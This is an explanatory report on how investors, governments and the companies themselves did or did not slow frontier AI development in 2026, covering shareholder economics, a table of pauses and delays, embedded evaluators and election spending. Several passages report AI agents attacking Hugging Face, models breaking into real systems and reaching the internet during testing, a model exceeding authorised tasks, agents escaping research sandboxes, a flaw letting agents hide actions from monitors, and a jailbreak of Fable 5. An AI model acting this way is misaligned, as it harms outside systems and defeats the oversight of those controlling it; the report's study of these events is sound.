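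Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, is stricter. Shareholders there can't inspect records to gather evidence for a lawsuit. A Texas company can also require anyone who sues on its behalf to own at least 3% of its stock. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion. In Delaware, $2 million of stock is enough to sue a listed public benefit corporation over its balancing duty.

Investors could refuse to buy shares on such terms, but many won't have a choice. Renta notes that Nasdaq has changed its rules so that large new companies can join a popular index much sooner. Funds that track the index must then buy the shares, whatever rights come with them.

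## Would investors want a slower or safer AI company?

The index funds that have to buy a newly listed AI company's shares also own parts of its customers, suppliers and rivals. If one of the company's models helps criminals shut down a bank or a chain of hospitals, the funds lose money there too. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) summarises the argument, known as universal ownership, that even a completely selfish investor with shares in everything has a reason to want companies to do less harm, because harm done by one can lower the profits of others.

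### A gain of 10 and a loss of 15

Suppose releasing a model early would add 10 to the developer's value and take 15 from all other listed companies combined. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company gains 0.5 on the developer and loses 0.75 on the rest, leaving it 0.25 worse off, so it should prefer a delay. A founder who owns 10% of the developer and nothing else gains 1 and should prefer to launch.

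The result depends on how much of each side an investor holds:

**investor's result = share of the developer × 10 − share of the other companies × 15**

A fund therefore wants the delay only if its percentage stake in the developer is less than 1.5 times its percentage stake in the other companies. A technology fund that owns 10% of the developer and 5% of the other companies would gain 1 and lose 0.75 from the launch, so it would favour the launch.

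This sum leaves out people who own no shares. If the release cost other companies 8 and the public 7, the fund with 5% of everything would come out 0.1 ahead, although the total damage would be the same. A useful model might also make other companies richer. If the model cost them 15 through cyberattacks but added 20 through cheaper software and faster research, the fund would again want the release.

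An investor who owns shares only in the developer also has some reason for caution, because accidents can lead to lawsuits and drive customers away. Meta's agreement to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety shows how large such costs can be. *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) quotes the law professor Jill Fisch on a more ordinary risk, that local opposition will delay or stop new data centres. Fisch thinks pointing out such a risk to other investors "potentially has an impact on stock prices".

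But shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of that through their shares.

### Why investors may still choose speed

The loss of 15 could also be an average. Suppose the release has a 1% chance of costing the rest of the market 1,500 and a 99% chance of costing it nothing. For a universal owner, this is as bad a bet as before. But 99 times out of 100, a fund manager who supported the release can report a gain, while one who opposed it can only tell clients that a disaster didn't happen.

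This difference between the people who own the money and the people who manage it has shown up over climate change. Gosling, Hirt and Gimenes (2026), in *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change?*, report on workshops with more than 60 large investors. Asset owners, such as pension funds, often saw climate change as a threat to their whole portfolio over decades. The asset managers they hire looked mostly at individual companies over a few years. Managers complained that their contracts rarely included owners' views on climate, so they had little reason to act on those views.

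An AI catastrophe is even harder to price. Canadian insurers paid out $8.55 billion for severe weather in 2024, according to paNOW's *Climate advocacy group calls out financial watchdogs on ‘voluntary approach’ failures* (2026). Investors can use such figures to estimate future losses, but they have no comparable record for pandemics caused with the help of AI. Human extinction can't have a proper market price, because no one who bet on it correctly could collect.

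Faster growth is much easier to measure, and investors say they want it. *Investor Activists Are Now Targeting Your AI Strategy*, by Dixon, Ryan and colleagues, describes a survey of more than 300 institutional investors by the communications firm Edelman Smithfield. The investors named faster AI-related growth than competitors as the most important AI-related reason to invest. They considered AI's contribution to revenue the best measure of a company's AI strategy, and they most wanted managers to explain how the company would use AI.

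Activist funds, which buy shares to push for changes, made similar demands in 2026. In February, Starboard Value told the travel company TripAdvisor that its pace of change was "unacceptable". In March, Irenic Capital told Snap that AI "can and should replace many existing roles". In April, Snap said it was cutting 16% of full-time jobs and would rely more on AI.

This is weaker evidence about frontier developers than it may appear. Most of the companies that activists target use AI rather than build the most powerful models, and the reported survey results don't cover whether a developer should hold back a dangerous model. Edelman Smithfield also advises companies on what to tell investors, so it benefits if those companies worry about the subject. According to *Activist Investors Are Holding Boards Accountable for AI Strategy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), activists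 want a "well-governed approach" to AI, but this mostly means clear priorities and spending that matches them.

Investors may also restrain AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety. The consultancy BCG surveyed more than 500 institutional investors with about $35 trillion between them and found they wanted bold long-term bets that didn't endanger near-term results. Shareholders who doubted that another data centre would pay for itself could slow a developer more than shareholders worried about biological weapons would.

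OpenAI's crisis in 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire its staff, is the clearest case of investors opposing a board that put a mission first. But the directors had given investors no safety reason to weigh against their losses. The episode is better evidence of how investors react when a board suddenly puts their whole stake at risk than of how they would react to a two-month delay justified by test results.

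Investors don't seem to mind a promise of caution, since they put more than $100 billion into Anthropic despite the warning in its prospectus that its mission might come first. They may have trusted the company's judgement or assumed the promise would never cost them much.

### Do shareholders want less harm than executives do?

*Technology governance shareholder activism* argues, more optimistically, that shareholders of technology companies should prefer technologies that do less harm to society than the ones executives prefer. It views investors and managers as competing for control of a large technology company, whereas scholars often treat such a company as a single actor that serves its investors.

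The study looked for this conflict in documents from the annual meetings of the fifty largest technology companies, picking out shareholder proposals meant to make technology less risky for society. Shareholders had raised concerns about AI, cloud computing and other technologies at Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The number of such proposals grew quickly from 2015, and by 2024 they made up a fifth of all shareholder proposals. Some influenced what the company did.

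The study links this growth to a wider social movement, which turned to shareholder meetings in the United States because it could not get laws passed. If this is right, many of the people who file these proposals are campaigners who would have preferred a law, and their proposals are weak evidence of what an ordinary pension fund wants.

Shareholder votes only partly support the claim that investors would want a slower or safer AI company. More than a third of Alphabet's independent votes backed a report on AI data, but most AI proposals won less support. A large minority of shareholders therefore wants more caution than executives do, at least when that only means publishing a report. At Snap and TripAdvisor, investors instead demanded that managers move faster.

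The study may also explain why executives at companies with serious social effects spend so heavily on political lobbying and on keeping control of the company. This fits Meta and Alphabet, where founders hold most of the votes, though those founders may have wanted the votes to avoid being fired rather than to resist safety proposals.

### Selling shares or voting them

An investor who dislikes what a company is doing can sell its shares or use them to vote. Selling is supposed to work by raising the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money. If enough people refuse to own the shares, the price falls, and the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

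*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimates how much a company's cost of capital rises when socially conscious investors avoid its shares. The estimate depends on how much money these investors have, how much of the economy they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. The last factor matters because other investors will readily buy shares that resemble what they already own. The estimated rise given in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business was less than 0.01%. The estimate was 0.08% with a trade group's generous count of socially conscious investors.

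A developer that raised $100 billion, slightly less than Anthropic did in November 2026, would pay about $80 million a year more for capital on the higher estimate and less than $10 million more on the lower. Neither amount would stop it from training a model. According to an early draft of Berk and van Binsbergen's paper, quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2022), socially minded investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investable wealth to change the cost of capital by more than 1%. Berk and van Binsbergen also found no effect in market data, so they recommend that such investors buy shares and vote them.

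Broccardo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which each company can be clean or dirty. A dirty company does damage of *h* to the world, and becoming clean costs it *d*. Investors give other people's welfare a weight of λ (lambda), which is 0 for someone completely selfish and 1 for someone who values others as much as themselves. A shareholder votes for the clean option if:

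**λ × (*h* − *d*) > the shareholder's own loss**

If a safety measure cost an AI company $100 million and prevented $300 million of damage, someone who owned a millionth of the company would lose $100. Even if they cared about others only a thousandth as much as about themselves, they would value the net benefit of $200 million at $200,000 and vote for the measure. A founder who owned a tenth of the company and had the same concern for others would lose $10 million and vote against it.

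Small shareholders can therefore do a lot of good by voting, even if they are only slightly altruistic. Selling takes much more altruism, because selfish investors buy the shares and undo most of the effect. Unless the most altruistic investors would pay most of the clean-up cost themselves, the model predicts that nobody sells and no company becomes clean. Investors who sell also have a reason to cheat, because once some companies have cleaned up, the remaining dirty ones offer better returns.

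If most investors are completely selfish, shareholder voting achieves nothing and selling shares works somewhat better. But selling can push companies into changes that do more harm than good, because the decision to sell depends on how strongly a few people feel rather than on the change's overall effect.

The advantage of voting depends on conditions that AI companies rarely meet. In the model, the vote binds the company and no founder can block it. Broccardo and colleagues name Zuckerberg's control of Facebook as a case where voting can't work. They also warn that if the law requires fund managers to vote only in their clients' financial interest, altruistic clients have no say.

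The model also assumes that everyone knows how much damage a company will do, but people disagree enormously about this for AI. A generous shareholder who thinks the safety measure above would prevent only $50 million of damage should vote against it. Advocates may therefore lose the votes of shareholders who care about the public but doubt the danger.

Selling shares may do more than voting to change people's minds. Journalists cover a shareholder vote at most twice, when the company announces it and when the votes are counted, but a divestment campaign makes news whenever a famous person or institution joins. A review that Broccardo and colleagues cite found that divestment had almost no lasting effect on the price of listed shares, but some effect on the cost of financing other kinds of investments. Investors who refused to fund a private company such as OpenAI might therefore achieve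 more than shareholders who sold Anthropic's stock.

### Has investor pressure worked elsewhere?

Shareholder activism has reduced pollution in some cases. Animal Ask, which advises animal advocacy groups, reviewed the research on shareholder activism and singled out a study by Naaraayanan and colleagues because it measured results rather than promises. In that study, companies targeted by environmental investors cut their pollution by an average of 13%. Only about a third of these campaigns went to a vote, so most of the bargaining happened in private. Animal Ask also found that companies agree more often when a request is cheap to meet.

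Gosling and colleagues saw the same pattern in the oil industry. Investors had some success in persuading large producers to measure and reduce leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. This costs fairly little and doesn't require a new strategy, and satellites can check the results. Requests to cut production or move into renewable energy on a large scale mostly failed. Investors' votes and private talks improved disclosure and led companies to set targets, but did not materially change the path of emissions.

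For an AI developer, the equivalent of fixing methane leaks might be keeping monitoring software running during every test, which OpenAI failed to do before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Investors could reasonably hope to win that change. Asking a developer to stop training more powerful models is more like asking an oil company to stop drilling.

Investors who win board seats don't necessarily change a company's strategy. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small fund that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board. It had argued that Exxon's strategy was bad for shareholders as well as the climate, and the biggest fund managers supported some of its candidates. Three years later Exxon completed its purchase of the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, so the new directors had not turned it away from oil.

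The campaign does show that a tiny shareholder can win a contest for board seats if it has a financial argument and no founder controls the votes. The billionaire Carl Icahn had no such argument when he tried to replace directors at McDonald's in 2022 over the treatment of pregnant pigs. He owned 200 shares, and his candidates got about 1% of the vote. Animal Ask quotes an anonymous investor who thought Icahn lost because he never explained how the change would help long-term returns. Such contests cost the challenger $1.8 million on average and as much as $25 million.

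Some activists have given up on investor pressure. Investors for Paris Compliance spent five years pressing Canadian companies to honour their voluntary climate promises, and announced in May 2026 that it was closing. Raimonde reports that the group found pressure from investors "only works at the margins". Renaud Gignac, one of its advisers, told paNOW that "it's hard to get big companies to budge" and that regulators must step in. *Shutting the door*, on the blog collapse2050, quotes what appears to be the group's own account of its meetings with banks and investors. In that account, the banks and investors admitted that they would keep making decisions they knew to be harmful because otherwise their competitors would, which is much the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

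The think tank Carbon Tracker disputes this reading, arguing that investor pressure shows up in what oil companies spend rather than in shareholder votes. As investors began to doubt future demand, they wanted dividends instead of new oilfields, and companies explored less. Carbon Tracker cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry's reserves and resources had fallen from more than 50 years' worth in 2014 to about 23 years' worth by 2023.

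Carbon Tracker says its research helped cause this change, and acknowledges that investors had become unhappy with expensive growth after the shale boom. Those investors were protecting their returns. AI investors could do the same if they came to think that spending on more computing power would be unprofitable, but in 2026 most of them expected it to be profitable.

Investors can also support regulation. Gosling and colleagues conclude that investors can add to the effect of government policy but can't replace it. But of 127 investors that had published climate targets by the end of 2024 under two leading frameworks, only five mentioned working on public policy. Broccardo and colleagues point out that investors have one advantage over governments, because a company can't escape its shareholders by moving to another country.

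### Buying in to gain influence

Some people worried about AI have put money into the companies that build it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI research.

Tallinn's investment in Anthropic didn't persuade the company to sign the petition. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions, although it welcomed the debate. Semafor's headline described Tallinn as an investor in hot AI start-ups who thinks he failed.

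Tallinn has since responded to people who ask why he invests in something he fears. He thinks AI would have developed about as quickly without his money. But he concedes that other people with similar worries may reason as he does, so he should consider what would happen if all of them invested or all of them refused. He has said he is open to changing his approach.

A larger investment didn't always give an investor more influence. Sam Bankman-Fried, who also funded efforts to reduce the danger from AI, put $500 million into Anthropic through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but the shares carried no voting rights. After FTX collapsed, its stake was sold for $884 million to help repay customers, according to Fortune (2025).

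A board seat gives someone more authority, but only while they hold it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on existential risks, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He left two years before the remaining directors dismissed Altman.

Safety-minded investors probably have the most influence when a company is young and has few other offers, because they can demand votes or a board seat in return for their money. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, few of these investors had enough money that their refusal to invest would matter to the company.

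## Who stopped or delayed AI work in 2026?

No shareholder vote is known to have stopped or delayed an AI model in 2026. The federal government interrupted two releases, and at least seven other pauses and delays seem to have been management's own decisions. Several of them affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

| When | What stopped | What prompted it | Who caused it |
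|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (a version with more safeguards came out on 9 June) | The model's skill at hacking | Management |
| 12 June | All use of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for about two and a half weeks | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Commerce Department |
| 26 June | General release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for 13 days | Officials' security concerns | Trump administration |
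| July–August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and early results from the Astra model | Management |
| July–August | Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into real systems during tests | Management |
| August | Parts of the development and release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for several weeks | The model's skill at hacking | Management |
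| 20 September | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models, for 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | Management |
| September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model went beyond its authorised tasks in tests | Management |
| By mid-September | Launch of a Meta model called Muse | Safety and security concerns | Management |

"Management" here means that the company took responsibility for the decision or the press attributed it to the company, and that nobody named a board committee, regulator or shareholder as the cause. The companies disclosed all of these events except the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the Muse delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

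### When the government stepped in

Anthropic released Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export control powers to ban all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a related model for selected customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone. A source close to the company said it had 90 minutes to comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

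The warning reportedly came from Anthropic's largest investor, Amazon. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce information useful for cyberattacks. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, yet this phone call did more to restrain a frontier developer than any shareholder proposal has. It is doubtful evidence that investor pressure works, though, because Amazon also competes with Anthropic and the government may have asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

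Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. It believed the evidence was a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. After reviewing it, Anthropic found that other public models could spot the same software flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, replied that the administration had first asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused".

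The government lifted the controls at the end of June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic had a commercial reason to settle the dispute, because the government had just shut off its products while it was preparing to sell shares.

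OpenAI was more cooperative. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners because the administration had asked it to stagger the release. TechSpot (2026) reports that the concerns behind the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. OpenAI began the general release on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

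No law required OpenAI to wait. An executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release, but Fortune (2026) notes that the framework didn't exist yet, and companies' participation was meant to be voluntary. Altman called the process a "collaborative back and forth", but told employees that OpenAI didn't consider it sustainable. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

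These two cases show that the federal government can act much faster than its record on legislation suggests. In the earlier example of a model that fails a biological weapons test a week before launch, officials might be able to intervene in time if someone told them the result. But an export control order bans only foreign users, so a company that could verify citizenship might keep selling to Americans.

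The bigger weakness is that these decisions depend on what the officials in office want. The Commerce Department didn't explain its security concern in its letter, and the administration published no standard that companies could meet or that advocates could ask it to apply again. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials who can withdraw a model without giving reasons could use that power to punish a company for such a refusal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

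### Anthropic's own delays

Anthropic restricted Mythos in April after its tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Gizmodo reports that around the same time the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Fable 5, released in June, had similar capabilities but more safeguards. The original Mythos was still available only to selected partners when Anthropic listed its shares in November.

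The summer pauses followed a failure in testing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a badly configured test environment run by another organisation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had stopped cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet.

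Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning. By 31 August it had resumed outside testing, according to Reuters, and most of the training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that some high-risk training environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. In its assessment of the incidents, the company later acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A safety committee that relied on those checks would have had no reason to delay the models.

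### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says this pause lasted two weeks and gives a second reason for slowing down: early evidence that Astra might be extremely good at hacking.

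OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Astra model. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and concluded that the new safeguards were good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would initially get access to the model's advanced hacking abilities.

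The pauses also changed how OpenAI trains models. Under the new procedure, automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these decisions.

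OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may have influenced this decision, because it requires safeguards during development for a model with Critical abilities. Management still decided whether Astra had reached that level and whether the safeguards were adequate. California's SB 53 probably didn't compel the decision, since OpenAI published a separate document to comply with that law.

Despite the new controls, a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

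While training was paused for those days, OpenAI let teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training. It announced all this on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, had published weaknesses they found in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the fixes.

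### Did a board committee or the trust intervene?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the legal power to order any of these delays at OpenAI, but neither OpenAI nor the committee appears to have said publicly that it did. The announcements of 18 August and 1 September describe what "we" paused and don't mention the committee. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, discussed the August changes. His role suggests OpenAI's research leaders were closely involved, but it doesn't prove they made the decision alone.

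The committee may have pressed for delays in private. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that it had twice requested them, but that was before any of the OpenAI pauses in the table. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so it was at least involved afterwards.

The evidence about Anthropic's trust is even weaker. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders agreed on delaying Mythos, but this is an outsider's interpretation, and he did not describe the trustees overruling anyone. The directors might not even vote on releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such questions.

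### Amodei's call for a slower pace

On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had spent part of the summer repairing their test systems. Amodei still thought the technology should be built, but wrote that building it too fast was "reckless".

According to ANI, he proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. It could not carry out the other two alone, and they matter more for the problem of competition, because an evaluator at one company can't slow down another.

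Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. At the end of September both companies also signed the voluntary White House accord, which calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the accord left open who would pay the evaluators and how much they could see.

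### Have the companies let evaluators in?

Anthropic has largely kept its promise. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask METR to remove information such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR can tell the public what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

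These removals can still hide a lot, as they did in METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom or less independence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish them. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with. Anthropic seems to accept this principle in its terms for METR. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, the terms require evaluators to be independent,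 for example by owning no shares in the company and taking none of its money.

OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed.
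- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These are respected organisations, and the work could be valuable. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the projects are short and that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages or talk to anyone they like. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can't publish a finding based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can prove it another way, though it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

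Employees may also be afraid to speak to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. All three consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their complaint that the access is much narrower than an employee's.

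Evaluators can't order a company to stop, even with full access. But they can make it harder for managers to hide a problem from the board, the state or the public, which could ease the shortage of information that weakens every route. They may also miss problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model will behave elsewhere. Testing gets harder when many AI agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

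### Pressure that leaves no record

Management may have been less independent than the table suggests. When OpenAI paused work on Astra, members of Congress were calling for new controls, including a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Lieu's office. California's attorney general opened his investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, the same month as OpenAI's second pause. Executives who expect a lawsuit or a strict new law have good reason to stop a risky training run before anyone orders them to, and to publicise the decision.

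Future investors could have a similar effect. Altman said in September that safety worries made this a bad time for OpenAI to list its shares (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). A company that hopes to sell shares in 2027 would not want its agents to break into another business before then. Anthropic was months from its own listing when it halted its tests. None of this proves that lawyers or investors caused a pause, but a company's announcement wouldn't necessarily mention their influence.

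The public also hears much more about delays companies made than about ones they considered and rejected. If an executive overruled a safety team in 2026 and nothing went wrong, outsiders would probably never find out.

The voluntary pauses may also have done little harm to the companies' competitive positions. Gadinis notes that Anthropic delayed Mythos when it felt it was ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted training after the July incidents, so neither held back alone. The interruptions were also too short to prevent the rapid progress that METR found at Anthropic in October.

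No directors, trustees or shareholders are known to have forced a delay on unwilling executives in any of the seven company decisions. Anthropic was the only company to object publicly to stopping, in June, and it still switched its models off the same day.

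## What have advocates done since 2023, and what has it achieved?

Soon after Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, AI safety advocates began to argue online about their methods. Some thought they had spent tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade staying on good terms with OpenAI because they expected board seats to give them influence. They still wanted friendly relations but also wanted to push back. They suggested writing an open letter about Altman's conduct, publishing an investigation of it, asking officials to examine OpenAI and Microsoft more closely, and talking to friends at OpenAI who had signed the staff letter against the directors.

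Others warned that Altman was much better at this kind of fight and that a public attack could backfire. Nobody had shown that the directors dismissed him over safety, and the later evidence suggests that they mostly didn't. But some advocates thought the directors' defeat was a poor guide to politics, because it happened inside a company where investors and staff both gained from moving fast, whereas politicians need votes and voters seemed to want more regulation.

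### The inside game

Until then, most advocates had worked quietly, taking jobs at AI companies, in governments and at think tanks, and trying to persuade the people around them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this an "inside game".

Advocates achieved a good deal in government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set up a transparency regime, Britain's AI Security Institute recruited researchers from the leading companies to test models, and the EU's AI Act included testing and transparency rules that advocates had championed. Inside the companies, safety researchers won large amounts of computing power for work on alignment. But much of this didn't last. Trump cancelled Biden's order, the EU moved to weaken and delay parts of its act, and OpenAI largely dismantled its safety teams.

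Some advocates also came to think that working with companies helped those companies look safer than they were. Felix De Simone, an organiser at the protest group PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate campaigners had taught him that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative".

Lobbying for state laws has produced more durable results. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are both weaker than advocates wanted, but the White House has so far failed to remove either. The campaigns also turned state legislators into national figures. Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, who both wrote AI laws, ran for Congress in 2026. By then, the AI industry had decided to oppose such legislators in elections.

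### Election spending

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate directly to candidates. It planned to support AI-friendly politicians from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave $50 million between them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

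Supporters of regulation answered with a network called Public First. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit that opposes "federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to WYSU (2026). The two sides' results, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives them, were these:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
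|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Supporters of regulation spent more than the industry's network, although Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments. Elon Musk spent far more than either, with more than $445 million on the elections.

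Bores's Democratic primary in New York was the most expensive fight between the two networks. It accounted for about two-fifths of their spending in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Events in the following months partly support him, although a losing candidate might be expected to say this. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and in October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

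In November Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million, its most on any general election race, supporting the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate race. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

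But some of Public First's Republicans lost too, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. And neither network's success rate is good evidence of its influence, because both often backed people who were likely to win anyway. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites a New York Times finding that the two networks had put $52.6 million into seats that were unlikely to change parties. The Intercept found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

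There is also little sign that money bought anyone's vote on AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he came out in favour of the kind of state rules its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for "federal guardrails". Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters' anger over AI far more than the industry's money.

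If he is right, Public First doesn't deserve much credit for the result either. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links Democratic victories to anger over data centres, and that anger was growing without help from safety groups.

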